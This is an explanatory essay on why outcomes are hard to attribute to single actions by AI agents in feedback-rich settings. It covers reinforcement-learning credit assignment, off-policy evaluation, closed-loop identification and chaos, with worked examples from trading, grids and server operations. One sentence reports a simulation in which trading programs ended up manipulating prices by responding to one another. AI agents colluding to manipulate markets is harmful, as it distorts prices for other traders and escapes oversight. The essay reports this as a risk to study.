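# Limits of attributing outcomes to single actions when AI agents act in feedback-rich environments

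## What it means to say that an action caused an outcome

Causal attribution means establishing which events contributed to an outcome and how much each mattered. Courts do it when they decide whether an exposure made someone ill, and engineers do it after a crash. It is harder to do for a single decision by an AI agent, a program that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions, often with little human direction at each step. Each action can change the conditions for later ones. For example, a sell order moves the price that the next order responds to, and restarting a server shifts its work to other servers. By the time something fails, many decisions by several programs and people have contributed, and anyone who singles out one of them has to explain in what sense it was the cause.

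### The terms

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) defines an agent as something that makes decisions, called actions, which change the state of its environment. The agent's policy gives the probability of each available action in every state. A run is the recorded sequence of situations, actions and results that ends in an outcome. Credit assignment means estimating how much each earlier action contributed to that outcome. In a closed loop, actions change the conditions that determine later actions.

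| Term | Trading | Grid operation | Computer operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | A program that sells a fund's shares | A program that relieves overloaded lines | A program that keeps a website running |
| Action | One order to sell 10,000 shares | One command to move load to another line | One command to restart a server |
| Policy | Sell faster when trading volume rises | Move load whenever a line nears its limit | Restart any server that stops answering |
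| Run | A day's prices, orders and trades | An evening's line loads and commands | The log from the first alarm to recovery |
| Outcome | The share price closes 5% lower | A district loses power | The site is down for an hour |
| Closed loop | The sales raise volume, which speeds up the selling | The moved load overloads the next line | The restart shifts traffic to other servers, which stop answering |

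Reviewers can easily confuse an action with a policy. Changing an action alters one step of one run, while changing a policy alters what the agent would do in every situation, including those the run never reached. "The agent should not have restarted the server" is a claim about an action, and it needs different evidence from "the agent should not restart servers under heavy load," which is a claim about a policy.

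### How far agents act in 2026

For finance, the main source is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the conduct regulator. Of the 105 firms that answered the detailed questions, 80% had deployed AI agents, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). At 46% of the firms, some agents carried out actions within preset rules, and at 22%, some needed human approval for certain actions. Only 2% had agents that could start and carry out actions in real time with limited human involvement. No more than 9% used agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, or planned to do so within a year. These figures are self-reported and the sample is small, but they are consistent with a report by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), *英国央行调查：80%金融机构已用AI智能体，仅2%赋予高自主权*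 (2026), that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades. However, older trading programs with fixed rules have placed orders without human review for decades, and they also form closed loops.

On power grids, agents mostly advise. The California grid operator uses a group of agents to check more than 500 requests for next-day equipment outages in under eight minutes each night, and human reviewers make the final decisions, according to *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* by Khuhro, an executive at the company that built the system. At PJM, another large American grid operator, the chief strategy officer ruled out autonomous operation of the grid (Khan, 2026, *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*). In Xiong'an, a new city in northern China, a dispatch agent on trial since February 2026 proposes ways to reroute power after a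 fault. Each instruction must pass a safety check and be confirmed by a person, and the system logs every step (李, 2026, *雄安有个“电力智能管家”*).

In Shenzhen, a model filters the alarms that reach the dispatchers of the city's distribution network. The number they watch has fallen from about 750 a day to under 50, according to *国内首个超大城市电网调度大模型“天璇-灵曦”在深圳运行满周年* (2026) in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily (科技日报). When the system forecasts an overload, it also triggers requests to companies that can turn down car chargers and air conditioning. Both functions create feedback, because the requests change the load that the system forecast, and dispatchers will not act on alarms that the filter removes. So an agent can shape an outcome even on a grid where humans issue every switching order.

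There are fewer figures for computer operations, and the closest ones again come from finance. DIGIT noted that operations and IT account for about 31% of the AI systems that UK firms reported, the largest share of any area. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), a worldwide survey, found a 79% share for process automation at the pilot stage or beyond. Neither figure is split between agents that may restart a live server and agents that draft reports about it.

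### An invented outage

The rest of this discussion uses a fictional case. An online shop runs a payment service, and two AI agents look after different parts of the shop's systems. One agent sees that the payment service is using too much memory and restarts it, which briefly takes it offline. The other agent has been working on a separate complaint about dropped payments. Shortly before the restart, it raised the retry limit, the number of times the shop's other programs resend a failed request.

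It is a busy evening. Requests that arrive during the restart fail, and the programs that sent them retry more often than they would have the day before. When the payment service comes back, it has to handle the backlog of retries as well as the evening's new requests. It cannot keep up, so more requests fail and are retried. The shop cannot take payments for the rest of the evening, although the restart ended long ago.

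### Three questions in one

Did the restart cause the outage? Three reviewers can answer differently and all be right, because they have heard different questions.

One reviewer looks up past restarts of the service and finds that nearly all were harmless. This reviewer is estimating an average effect, which is how much an action changes the outcome on average across comparable cases. A second reviewer asks whether the shop would have stayed up that evening if the agent had not restarted the service. If so, the restart was a but-for cause, an action without which the outcome would not have occurred. The third reviewer asks who should be held responsible for the lost sales.

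*The Probability of Causation* (2017) uses a headache to distinguish average effects from but-for causes. Experiments on groups of people can answer whether aspirin will help Ann's headache, which is a question about the effects of a cause. Courts mostly need to answer questions about the cause of an effect, such as whether the aspirin Ann took is the reason her headache went away. Group evidence bears on these questions only indirectly. Ann either took the aspirin or did not, so nobody can observe both outcomes for her. Researchers therefore use group averages instead, as *From What Ifs to Insights* (2025) explains.

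An action's average effect does not settle how likely it is that the action caused a particular outcome. Suppose that a fund tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to place a large sell order, and that over many days the price drops sharply on 12% of the days with the order and on 10% of the days without it. The average effect is two percentage points. If selling never prevents a drop, then 10 of every 12 drops on selling days would have happened anyway, and the chance that the order was a but-for cause of any one of them is one in six. But the same percentages would appear if, in every 100 selling days, the order caused all 12 drops and prevented 10 others that would have happened without it. In that case the chance is 100%. More coin tosses will not narrow this range, but knowledge of the mechanism can, for instance good reason to believe that a large sell order never holds a price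 up.

An average can also hide cases in which the action made no difference. *Probability of Root Cause* (2026) gives the example of diet, which may cause high blood pressure in a population but not in a particular patient, whose blood pressure would have been the same on any diet. The paper also warns that when someone traces a failure back link by link, a cause of a cause need not be a cause of the final effect. For example, a bad command might crash a server, and the crash might bring a backup into use that keeps the website running. The command caused the switch to the backup, and the switch kept the site up after the crash, but the site would have stayed up without the command.

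Responsibility depends on duties and foresight as well as on causes. In the shop's outage, it matters who allowed an agent to change the retry limit and whether either agent had any information about the other's work. An action can be a but-for cause of an outcome and still be blameless, as when an agent follows a sound instruction that happens to turn out badly. Someone may also have to answer for an outcome that would have occurred without them, as when two agents each send enough traffic to bring down a server. Rules for assigning responsibility are part of overseeing agents, and causal findings are only one input to those rules.

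### Seeing an action and making it happen

Reviewers who rely on logs can also confuse two probabilities that the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation distinguishes. P(outcome | action observed) is the probability of the outcome in cases where the record contains the action. P(outcome | do(action)) is its probability if someone made the action happen in every case, whatever the circumstances. The two differ whenever the circumstances that prompt an action also affect the outcome. Agents are built to respond to circumstances, so for them the two nearly always differ.

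In an invented example, a grid agent can move load away from a substation. Over 1,000 hours, the substation is under strain in 100 and calm in 900. The agent moves load in 80 of the strained hours and 20 of the calm ones. Equipment never trips (disconnects to protect itself) in a calm hour. In a strained hour, it trips 30% of the time if the agent has moved load and 50% if it has not.

The log then contains 100 hours in which the agent moved load, and equipment tripped in 24 of them (24%). It tripped in 10 of the 900 other hours (about 1%). If the agent had moved load in all 1,000 hours, equipment would have tripped in 30 of them (3%). If it had never moved load, equipment would have tripped in 50 (5%). Moving load therefore prevents trips, but it looks harmful in the log because the agent acts when trouble is already under way.

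In symbols, with s for the state of the system before the action:

P(outcome | do(action)) = Σₛ P(outcome | action, s) × P(s)

P(outcome | action observed) = Σₛ P(outcome | action, s) × P(s | action)

The two versions differ only in the last factor. The do-version weights each state by how often it occurs overall, while the observed version weights it by how often it occurs when the agent acts. The correction works only if s includes everything that influenced both the agent's choice and the outcome, and an operations log seldom records that much. Even a perfect correction gives an average effect, which does not show whether a particular trip would have happened anyway.

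### What makes attribution hard, and when it is easy

Delay is the most familiar difficulty. Pignatelli and colleagues point out that most decision problems take a long time to finish and give feedback late, with little indication of which action produced it. This makes it hard to tell good decisions from luck. In their simplest example, a small maze, the first move alone determines whether the agent reaches the reward. A reviewer who looked at the last move before the reward would be studying a choice that did not affect the outcome.

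In a system with feedback, an action also affects the outcome through the responses it provokes. In the shop's outage, the restart was brief, and the repeated requests caused the rest of the outage. In markets, the responses come from other traders. Researchers at the Wharton School simulated trading programs that could not communicate and found that, by repeatedly responding to one another, the programs could end up manipulating prices (凤凰网). The record of such trading may contain no single manipulative order. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has examined the same kind of risk, in which agents at different institutions respond to similar information. The Bank warned in November 2026 that more autonomous AI could amplify market swings (Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026)).

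Two actions interact when the effect of one depends on the other. If the shop would have stayed up without the restart, and would also have stayed up with the old retry limit, then both actions are but-for causes of the outage, and the test doesn't measure how much each contributed. Dividing the effect between them requires another rule, such as the Shapley value, which averages the effect each action adds across every order in which the actions could be added.

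Some systems are also so sensitive to small changes that two almost identical states soon develop differently. In these systems, the but-for test counts too many things as causes. If sending an order a millisecond later would have changed what happened that afternoon, then the order's timing is a but-for cause of what happened, and so are thousands of other details too minor to include in a report.

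None of this applies to a short, isolated and repeatable chain of events. For example, an agent deletes a configuration file, and a program that needs the file stops a second later. The program runs again when an engineer restores the file and stops when the engineer deletes it again. Nothing else had time to intervene and the test can be repeated, so "the deletion caused the failure" is a plain statement of fact.

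Simulated grids come close to this. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes GridDebugAgent, which uses a large language model to repair faults in a simulated power network. The agent can adjust a generator, switch a line or cut some customers' load. After each change, it recalculates the power flows and checks whether any line carries more than its limit or any voltage is more than 5% from its nominal value. It can also save snapshots of the network. An engineer could restore a snapshot, leave out one action, recalculate, and measure the difference that action made at that step, which operators of a live grid cannot do.

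## Theory: why delay hides the effect of one action

Operators who cannot restore a snapshot have to compare many runs. Reinforcement learning has the most developed theory of how to do this, because its programs depend on credit assignment. The theory is precise about averages but less clear about credit itself. Pignatelli and colleagues found little discussion of what credit is mathematically, or how it differs from a general measure of an action's influence.

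### Return, value and advantage

The return, G, is the sum of the rewards from a given step to the end of the run. (Many methods discount later rewards, but the examples here do not.) If the shop counts each completed payment as a reward of 1, the return is the number of payments it takes in the rest of the evening. The value V(s) is the average return when the agent starts in state s and follows its usual policy. The action value Q(s,a) is the average return when the agent first takes action a and then follows its usual policy. The advantage is the difference between them:

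A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Suppose the payment service runs short of memory on some evenings, and the agent restarts it on half of them and waits on the other half. If the agent restarts it, an outage follows on 5% of evenings and the shop takes 2,000 payments. Otherwise it takes 10,000, so Q = 9,600 for restarting. If the agent waits, the service crashes on 20% of evenings and the shop takes 4,000 payments. Otherwise it takes 10,000, so Q = 8,800 for waiting. The value of the state is the average of the two, 9,200, so restarting has an advantage of +400.

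The action has the same advantage on the evening of the outage, because the figure is an average over all evenings that start this way, including the bad ones. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) makes the same distinction between action values, which concern "what would happen if", and counterfactuals, which concern "what would have happened if".

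The advantage also depends on the agent's policy. If the agent restarted the service every time, V would equal Q for restarting and the advantage would be zero, even if every restart caused an outage. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) lists a similar property as desirable, that actions the policy would have taken anyway get less credit. That suits training, but a reviewer usually wants to compare the action with a stated alternative. Here, restarting gains 800 payments on average compared with waiting.

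The definition of the state also matters. If the record leaves out the retry limit, the 9,600 figure combines evenings under the old limit with evenings under the new one, even though restarts could be safe under one limit and disastrous under the other.

### Two ways to estimate it, and their costs

The simplest estimate averages the returns of all runs that contain the action. With enough comparable runs it is correct, but each return also reflects everything else that happened in the run, which adds noise. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) show in *RUDDER* that the variance of the return at one step is the variance that arises at that step plus the expected variance from the steps after it.

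For example, suppose an action adds exactly 1 to the return, and each of 100 later steps adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The variances add up to 100, so the return has a standard deviation of 10. In a comparison of one run with the action and one without it, the run with the action comes out ahead only about 53% of the time. An experimenter who wants an 80% chance of detecting the effect, in a test at the 5% significance level, needs this many runs in each arm:

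n = 2 × 100 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 1² = 1,568

With 1,000 later steps, each arm needs 15,680 runs. Both figures assume that chance decides which runs contain the action and that the noise at one step does not affect the noise at the next. If feedback made all 100 shocks move together, the standard deviation would be 100 and each arm would need 156,800 runs.

The second method, bootstrapping, avoids most of this noise. After each step, the program moves its estimate for that step towards the reward it just received plus its current estimate for the next step. Because it doesn't wait for the end of the run, each update includes the noise of only one step. The drawback is bias, because the estimate for the next step may be wrong, and the effect of a late reward spreads back to earlier estimates only one step at a time.

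A delayed reward can take many runs to affect the estimates for earlier steps. Suppose all estimates start at zero, the only reward is a 1 at the end of the run, and each update moves an estimate a tenth of the way to its target. The first run raises the estimate for the last step to 0.1, and the second can raise the estimate for the step before it by 0.01. The estimate for the step five places before the last doesn't change until the sixth run, when it rises by one millionth. Later updates add to this, but Arjona-Medina and colleagues proved that in the general case, where runs take varying paths, the number of updates needed to remove the bias grows exponentially with the delay.

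A common remedy, the eligibility trace, passes each surprise back to all earlier steps at once, shrinking it by a fixed factor for each step back. With a factor of 0.9, an action taken 100 steps earlier receives about 0.003% of it. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019) object in *Hindsight Credit Assignment* that such methods use time as a stand-in for relevance. In the shop's outage, a trace would give most of the blame to the agents' last actions, which came long after the restart.

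### Moving the reward to an earlier step

RUDDER's own remedy is to move the reward. A neural network with a memory reads a run step by step and predicts the final return after each step. Each step then receives the change in the prediction as its reward. With exact predictions, that change is on average:

credit at step t = Q(sₜ, aₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

If the outcome is success or failure, the credit is the change in the probability of success. Arjona-Medina and colleagues proved that moving rewards this way leaves the best policies unchanged. They also proved that, if the predictions are exact, the expected future reward is zero at every step, so the program only has to average immediate rewards.

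However, the difference between two predictions reflects everything that happened between them. Suppose the shop has a 95% chance of getting through the evening. An advertisement then brings a rush of customers while the agent deletes old log files, and the chance drops to 60%. The deletion receives a credit of −35 points, although it had no effect on the shop's chances. This does little harm in training, because the program compares actions within the same state, and rushes also arrive when the agent is doing something else. But the figure would be misleading in a review of that one evening.

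The paper calls a related problem "explaining away". Once a long queue of failed payments has built up, a network can predict the outage from the queue alone and give the restart no credit. RUDDER counters this by feeding the network the differences between consecutive steps, so that later inputs do not contain the whole history.

RUDDER learned much faster than older methods on small tasks with long delays. Across 52 Atari games, it learned faster than a standard method on 32 and slower on 20, and its final scores were higher on 29 and lower on 23. Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that RUDDER can create spurious rewards. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes several successors, one of which gives every step an equal share of the return. Programs can learn from these equal shares even though they don't show which step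 mattered.

### Reasoning back from the outcome

Harutyunyan and colleagues turn the question around and ask how relevant a past action was, given what happened later. Suppose the agent restarts the service in 20% of the cases where memory is short. Among the cases that ended in an outage, it had restarted the service in 60%. The hindsight ratio compares the two:

h(restart | state, outage) / π(restart | state) = 0.6 / 0.2 = 3

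Here π is the agent's policy and h is the probability of the action once the outcome is known. By Bayes' rule, the ratio h/π equals P(outage | state, restart) / P(outage | state), so an outage is three times as probable after a restart as it is on average in that state. A ratio of 1 means the action did not change the probability of the outcome.

A program first learns h by predicting past actions from the state and the outcome. It then multiplies each later reward by the ratio for the state in which the reward arrived, and adds up the weighted rewards to get the action's value. Rewards with a ratio of 1 drop out of the advantage, which removes noise unrelated to the action. Each run can also inform the estimates for actions the agent did not take.

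A second version multiplies the whole return by 1 − π/h. Harutyunyan and colleagues interpret this factor as the action's impact when later decisions and chance stay the same, but it does not measure that impact in a single run. Consider the fund that tosses a coin to decide whether to sell. If the price drops on 12% of selling days and 10% of other days, the factor for a drop after a sell order is 1 − 11/12, or one-twelfth. The factor is the same whether the order was the but-for cause of one in six of those drops or of all of them.

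There are also practical limits. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) names learning h from limited data as an open question, and data on serious outages is limited because they are rare. *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) notes that programs must often assign credit from one sampled run, although good credit assignment should account for other outcomes that chance could have produced.

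Counterfactual credit assignment is meant to separate skill from luck. Mesnard and colleagues give the example of Alice, who plays football badly but wins because her new teammate, Megan, is excellent. An ordinary baseline assumes an average teammate and an even chance of winning, so the victory makes Alice's mistakes look like good play. After the game, Megan's skill is known, and a baseline that includes it predicts a win, so Alice's play gets almost no credit.

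The method therefore compares the return with V(s, Φ), where Φ is information from later in the run. Given the state, Φ must be independent of the action. The estimate of how to improve the policy then stays unbiased, and the variance of the advantage estimate does not increase. In the 100-step example, suppose the record includes 90 of the random shocks and the action affected none of them. Subtracting them leaves a variance of 10, so the experimenter needs about 157 runs per arm instead of 1,568.

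That condition is hard to meet in a closed loop, and fewer later measurements meet it the longer the feedback runs. The number of customers who visit the shop in the first minutes may qualify, since a brief restart hardly affects it. The number of retries does not qualify because the restart caused some of them, so a baseline that included it would hide part of the restart's effect.

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* describes a later variant that treats luck as a rank. If a run's return was in the bottom tenth for the action taken, the method compares it with the bottom tenth for the other actions. This answers the but-for question only if a run would have kept its rank under another action. For the fund, this assumes that the order never prevents a drop, which gives the lowest answer in the range, one in six.

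### Judging another policy from old logs

Reviews often end with a proposal about a policy, such as making the agent wait when traffic is heavy. Off-policy evaluation estimates, from logs made under one policy, what another policy would have earned. The basic method gives each logged run a weight:

w = [π_new(a₁|s₁) / π_log(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π_new(a_T|s_T) / π_log(a_T|s_T)]

The estimate is the average of w × G over all runs. A run that the new policy would produce twice as often as the logging policy counts twice. The estimate is correct on average if the analyst knows the logging policy's probabilities, that policy has some chance of taking every action the new one would take, and no unrecorded factor influenced both the actions and the outcome.

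The weight is a product over steps, so it can grow exponentially with their number, a problem researchers call the curse of horizon. If the logging policy chose between two actions with equal probability at each step, a fixed alternative sequence of 20 actions would appear on average once in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 runs. A matching run would get a weight of 1,048,576 and all the others would get zero. Even with a million logged runs, there is a 39% chance that none matches, and the estimate would then be zero regardless of the alternative's value.

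Smaller changes to a policy cause the same problem over more steps. If the new policy takes one action 60% of the time instead of 50%, then after 100 steps the weights are so uneven that 10,000 logged runs provide about as much information as 200 runs of the new policy.

Evaluating a change to one action is easier in this respect. If the agent returns to its old policy afterwards, every ratio but one equals 1, so the weight does not grow with the length of the run. The noise from later steps remains, as in the 1,568-run example. The logs must also include cases where the agent took the alternative action. If an agent always restarts the service at 90% memory use, there is no record of what waiting would have done.

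Doubly robust estimators add a model of the system. The model predicts the new policy's return, and the logged runs correct the prediction:

estimate = average of { V̂(s₁) + Σₜ wₜ × [rₜ + V̂(sₜ₊₁) − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ)] }

V̂ and Q̂ are the model's predictions for the new policy, rₜ is the reward at step t, and wₜ is the product of the ratios up to that step. The term in square brackets is the model's error at that step. If the model is exact, these errors average to zero even with the wrong weights. If the weights are right, the corrections remove the model's bias. So only one of the two has to be right, but when the model is poor, the corrections still use the same exploding weights.

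Marginalised estimators drop most of the product. They weight each step by how often the new policy would reach that state, relative to how often it appears in the logs. If a server is either healthy or strained at each step, 20 two-way choices produce over a million histories but only 40 combinations of state and step. This reduction requires the recorded state to include everything that affects later steps. If the whole history matters, each history is a separate state and the estimator again uses the full product.

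Better statistics cannot remove the problem entirely. Suppose two environments differ only in what happens at the end of one particular sequence of 20 two-option actions. Their logs are indistinguishable until that sequence appears, and an analyst needs about 3.1 million uniformly random runs for a 95% chance of seeing it once. Jiang and Li proved a general version of this limit in 2016. When every history is its own state, no unbiased estimator can have a lower variance than a doubly robust one with an exact model, and that variance can still grow exponentially with the length of the run. In 2020, Wang, Foster and Kakade proved that the number of runs needed can also grow exponentially with their length, even when the values follow a simple linear formula and the logs cover all its inputs well.

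### Language-model agents in 2026

The standard way to train language-model agents does little to separate the effects of individual steps. In GRPO, a widely used method, the agent attempts the same task several times, and every step of an attempt gets the same credit, which is the attempt's score minus the group's average. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a wrong tool call at turn 3 that receives the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it. In one software-engineering set-up, agents averaged about 64 turns per task. Zhang's survey counts 56 new methods for assigning credit more finely between January 2024 and July 2026.

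*TrajEvolve* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts the steps of successful runs into necessary and redundant. Its program deletes a step, along with any later steps that depend on it, and executes the rest again. If the task still succeeds, the program labels the step redundant. This is a real intervention, but it only tests whether the remaining recorded commands work. A live agent might have noticed the gap and done something else. The labels also need careful interpretation. In one example from the paper, an agent opens a cabinet, walks to the bathroom for no reason, walks back and takes the clothes. Deleting only the walk back makes the task fail, although the whole detour was unnecessary. The program labels steps that only gather information as necessary by default, because deleting them doesn't change the result of a replay.

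The strongest claim is in the title of a December 2026 paper by Fan, Zheng and colleagues, *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*. They use a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities, and ask it whether each step of a run made progress towards completing the task. They standardise the answers and add them to the credit that GRPO or a similar method already gives.

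This method works well for training. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, a small model trained with GRPO completed 63.7% of the tasks in unfamiliar rooms, and adding the step scores raised this to 92.9%. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, success rose from 59.1% to 72.2%. The scores also help when every attempt at a task fails and GRPO has almost nothing to learn from. Scoring a full ALFWorld training run cost less than $20.

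The scores may not measure the effects of steps, because the decision model has access to the run's outcome, which can influence its answers. Fan and colleagues checked this on ALFWorld, where the kind of step explained 39% of the variation in scores and the outcome only 7%. On WebShop, however, they tell the model to use the outcome. In one pair of runs, the purchase scored above 0.9 in the successful run and below 0.1 in the failed one.

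Raw scores can also discourage a necessary action. Early in WebShop training, searches scored 0.46 on average and purchases 0.08, because the untrained agent bought the wrong products. An agent trained on these scores learned to buy less, although buying is the only way to succeed. Fan and colleagues fixed this by comparing purchases only with other purchases.

Better training does not show that the scores are right either. In a small test with one training run per version, Fan and colleagues reworded the question so that it also gave credit for some returns to places the agent had already visited. Success in unfamiliar rooms was 77.1% with the new wording and 82.9% with the old one, compared with 26.4% for GRPO alone at the same stage. The two wordings call for different scores for some steps, so they cannot both measure true effects, yet both produced much better agents. Scores that are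 bad enough do harm training. A simple rule that rewarded any new action with a visible effect taught the agent to keep looking around, and success fell to 5.2%.

The direct test would return to the state before a step, try a different action and compare the results with the score. Fan and colleagues do not report such a test, although a replay audit discussed later shows that ALFWorld allows it. They ran the decision model on four benchmarks for locating errors, but report its cost and speed there, not its accuracy. The title's claim therefore holds for training on these two benchmarks, but the paper does not establish how much any one step contributed.

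Zhang describes how to measure the effect of a single action. The experimenter must restore the same state for each run, including anything hidden that affects what follows, and specify an alternative action for comparison. After the two actions, both branches must continue under the same policy and rules. The average difference between their outcomes is an unbiased estimate of the action's effect under those conditions. Scores from judges and reward models are only predictions until someone checks them against such comparisons.

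Zhang also proves that text logs alone may not show whether an action helped or harmed. Suppose a server has a hidden fault half the time. The agent detects the fault through a signal that the log does not record, restarts the server when the fault is present and waits otherwise. The server stays up every time. In one world, restarting is always safe and waiting with a fault would bring the server down, so restarting raises the chance of staying up by 50 percentage points on average. In another, waiting is always safe and restarting without a fault would bring the server down, so restarting lowers the chance by 50 points on average. Both worlds produce the same logs, however many runs they cover. A single run in which the agent waited despite the fault would distinguish them.

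## Theory: how feedback and chaos distort the evidence

Zhang's server agent always responded correctly to the hidden fault, so its logs had no record of what happens when it doesn't. Thermostats create the same problem, which economists and control engineers have studied for decades.

### The thermostat problem

The thermostat comparison comes from the economist Milton Friedman, whose *The Fed's Thermostat* (2003) likened American inflation before the mid-1980s to the temperature in a room without a thermostat, and inflation afterwards to the temperature in the same room with a reasonably good one. Other economists used the comparison to pose a puzzle about evidence. A perfect thermostat adjusts the heating to offset changes in the weather, so the room stays at the same temperature. Heating and room temperature are then uncorrelated, even though the heating keeps the room warm.

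Imperfect control can be even more misleading. Let y be the room's temperature in degrees above or below its target, d the push from the weather, and u the push from the heating, compared with its usual level:

y = u + d

One extra unit of heating raises the temperature by one degree, so the true effect is +1. Suppose the thermostat offsets 90% of the weather, so that u = −0.9d. When the weather pushes the temperature down by 10 degrees, the heating adds 9, and the room is still 1 degree too cold. The log therefore pairs high heating with a cold room. An analyst who fits a line to it gets this slope:

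cov(y,u) / var(u) = (0.1 × −0.9) / 0.9² = −1/9

Heating appears to cool the room. More readings won't correct this, because they all lie on the same line. Washington Monthly published a version in which a driver overestimates the engine's power and doesn't press the pedal far enough on hills, so the car slows down whenever the driver presses the pedal.

Recording the weather does not solve this problem either, because this thermostat always responds to the same weather in the same way. That leaves an analyst no cases to compare, unlike at the substation, where the agent sometimes left the load alone under strain. *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* (2021) shows that small random errors in the heating setting are enough to solve the problem. If the analyst has records of both the heating and the weather, an ordinary regression can then recover the true effect of each.

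Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a controller that keeps adjusting its output until a variable returns to its target. Over 1,000 simulated seconds, the output's correlation was 0.002 with the variable it directly controlled and −0.999 with the outside disturbance, which was linked to the output only through that variable. Many methods for inferring causes from data assume that causally linked variables are uncorrelated only by unlikely coincidence. A good controller removes the correlation between its output and the variable it controls by design, and Kennaway found that the correlation stays absent when the settings change.

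An AI agent can produce the same pattern. Suppose one of the shop's agents keeps response times steady by adding servers whenever traffic rises. Its logs show no relation between the number of servers and response times. A reviewer might conclude that the extra servers are useless and switch the agent off, and responses would then slow down the next time traffic rose.

### Learning about a system while it is under control

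Control engineers use the term closed-loop identification for working out how a system responds to its inputs from records made while a controller was running. Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976) explain in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop* that methods based on correlation, applied directly to such records, return the inverse of the controller. In the example, the thermostat's rule amounts to u = −9y, so the slope of −1/9 describes the thermostat and gives no information about the room.

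A model of how the room changes over time can also fail. Suppose the room's gap from its target develops from hour to hour like this:

next gap = 0.9 × gap + 0.5 × heating

If the thermostat sets heating to −1 × gap, each gap is 0.4 times the one before, apart from random disturbances. The log would look the same if heating had no effect and gaps shrank to 40% of their size each hour by themselves, or if gaps grew by 40% an hour without heating and each unit of heating had an effect of 1. Gustavsson and colleagues show that in such a case infinitely many models fit equally well, even if the analyst knows the thermostat's rule, and that the analyst cannot tell from the data afterwards whether they have found the right one.

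One remedy is to change the controller. If the thermostat spends some weeks at −0.4 × gap, each gap in those weeks is 0.7 times the one before. Only the true values, 0.9 and 0.5, fit both this result and the earlier one. No change would be necessary if the thermostat responded to an old reading, because heating would no longer be a fixed multiple of the current gap and the analyst could separate the two effects. More generally, *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems with Output Perturbation* (Hu, Zachariah and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for a widely used class of linear models, ordinary logs are sufficient when the controller is complex enough, or the delay long enough, relative to the system.

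Otherwise, engineers can add a small random disturbance, e, to the input. The heating becomes u = −0.9d + e, and the temperature becomes y = 0.1d + e. Because chance sets e, it has no relation to the weather, and the analyst can use it to isolate the effect of heating:

cov(y,e) / cov(u,e) = var(e) / var(e) = 1

This is the true effect. Suppose the weather's push has a standard deviation of 10 degrees and e has one of 1 degree. With 10,000 independent readings, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.1. The room becomes less steady, with a temperature standard deviation of 1.4 degrees instead of 1. Hu and colleagues prove that a small, sufficiently varied disturbance always makes their systems identifiable, and they design disturbances that keep the extra variation within limits the operator chooses. Their proof assumes a linear system and a known, fixed controller, so it doesn't cover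 most language-model agents. The logic of the random disturbance applies more widely, since it is the same as that of the fund's coin toss.

Disturbances from outside can serve the same purpose. In an exercise from Linköping University's *Computer Exercises in System Identification* (2023), students predict the controller's input from changes in its target, then use only the predicted part to estimate the system. When they instead apply a standard frequency analysis directly to the 10,000 measurements, the system's noise acting through the feedback produces a false peak with a narrow uncertainty band. For power grids, *Closed Loop Load Model Identification Using Small Disturbance Data* (2019) notes that bias tends to be small when outside disturbances are large relative to the system's internal noise.

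If an agent restarts a server at 90% memory use, operators could introduce the disturbance by choosing the threshold at random between 88% and 92%. They would learn the average effect of restarting slightly earlier or later, but not the effect of never restarting. They would have to start randomizing before anything goes wrong, because they can't randomize actions the agent has already taken.

### How chaos limits prediction

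The thermostat's room forgets small disturbances. A gap that shrinks to 40% every hour is a ten-thousandth of its original size after ten hours, so an early action leaves almost no trace. In a chaotic system, small differences grow instead. The distance between two almost identical states increases roughly as:

distance at time t = initial distance × e^(λt)

The rate λ is the Lyapunov exponent, and a chaotic system has a positive one. If a forecaster can tolerate an error of a certain size, the forecast is usable until about:

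t = (1/λ) × ln(tolerance / initial error)

A simple example is the doubling map, which doubles a number between 0 and 1, drops any whole-number part, and repeats. Starting from 0.3, this gives 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and so on. Small differences double at every step, so λ = ln 2, or about 0.69. Suppose someone knows the starting number to within 2⁻²⁰, slightly less than a millionth. After 10 steps the range of possible values is about a thousandth wide, and after 20 it covers everything from 0 to 1. Measuring the start a thousand times more precisely would add only 10 steps.

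Agents can make a non-chaotic system chaotic. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested three learning methods on seven simulated control tasks. Without an agent, none of the tasks amplified small differences. With a trained agent in control, the four most complex tasks became chaotic under all three methods. In one of them, a walking robot, changing the torso's starting angle by 0.0005 degrees led to clearly different behaviour after 50 steps and very different total rewards.

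The results also depended on what the researchers measured. In the simpler tasks, one method produced chaotic movements but stable rewards. The agent kept a pole balanced along an unpredictable path. An action can therefore change the whole course of a run without changing its result.

### When a small change has no stable effect

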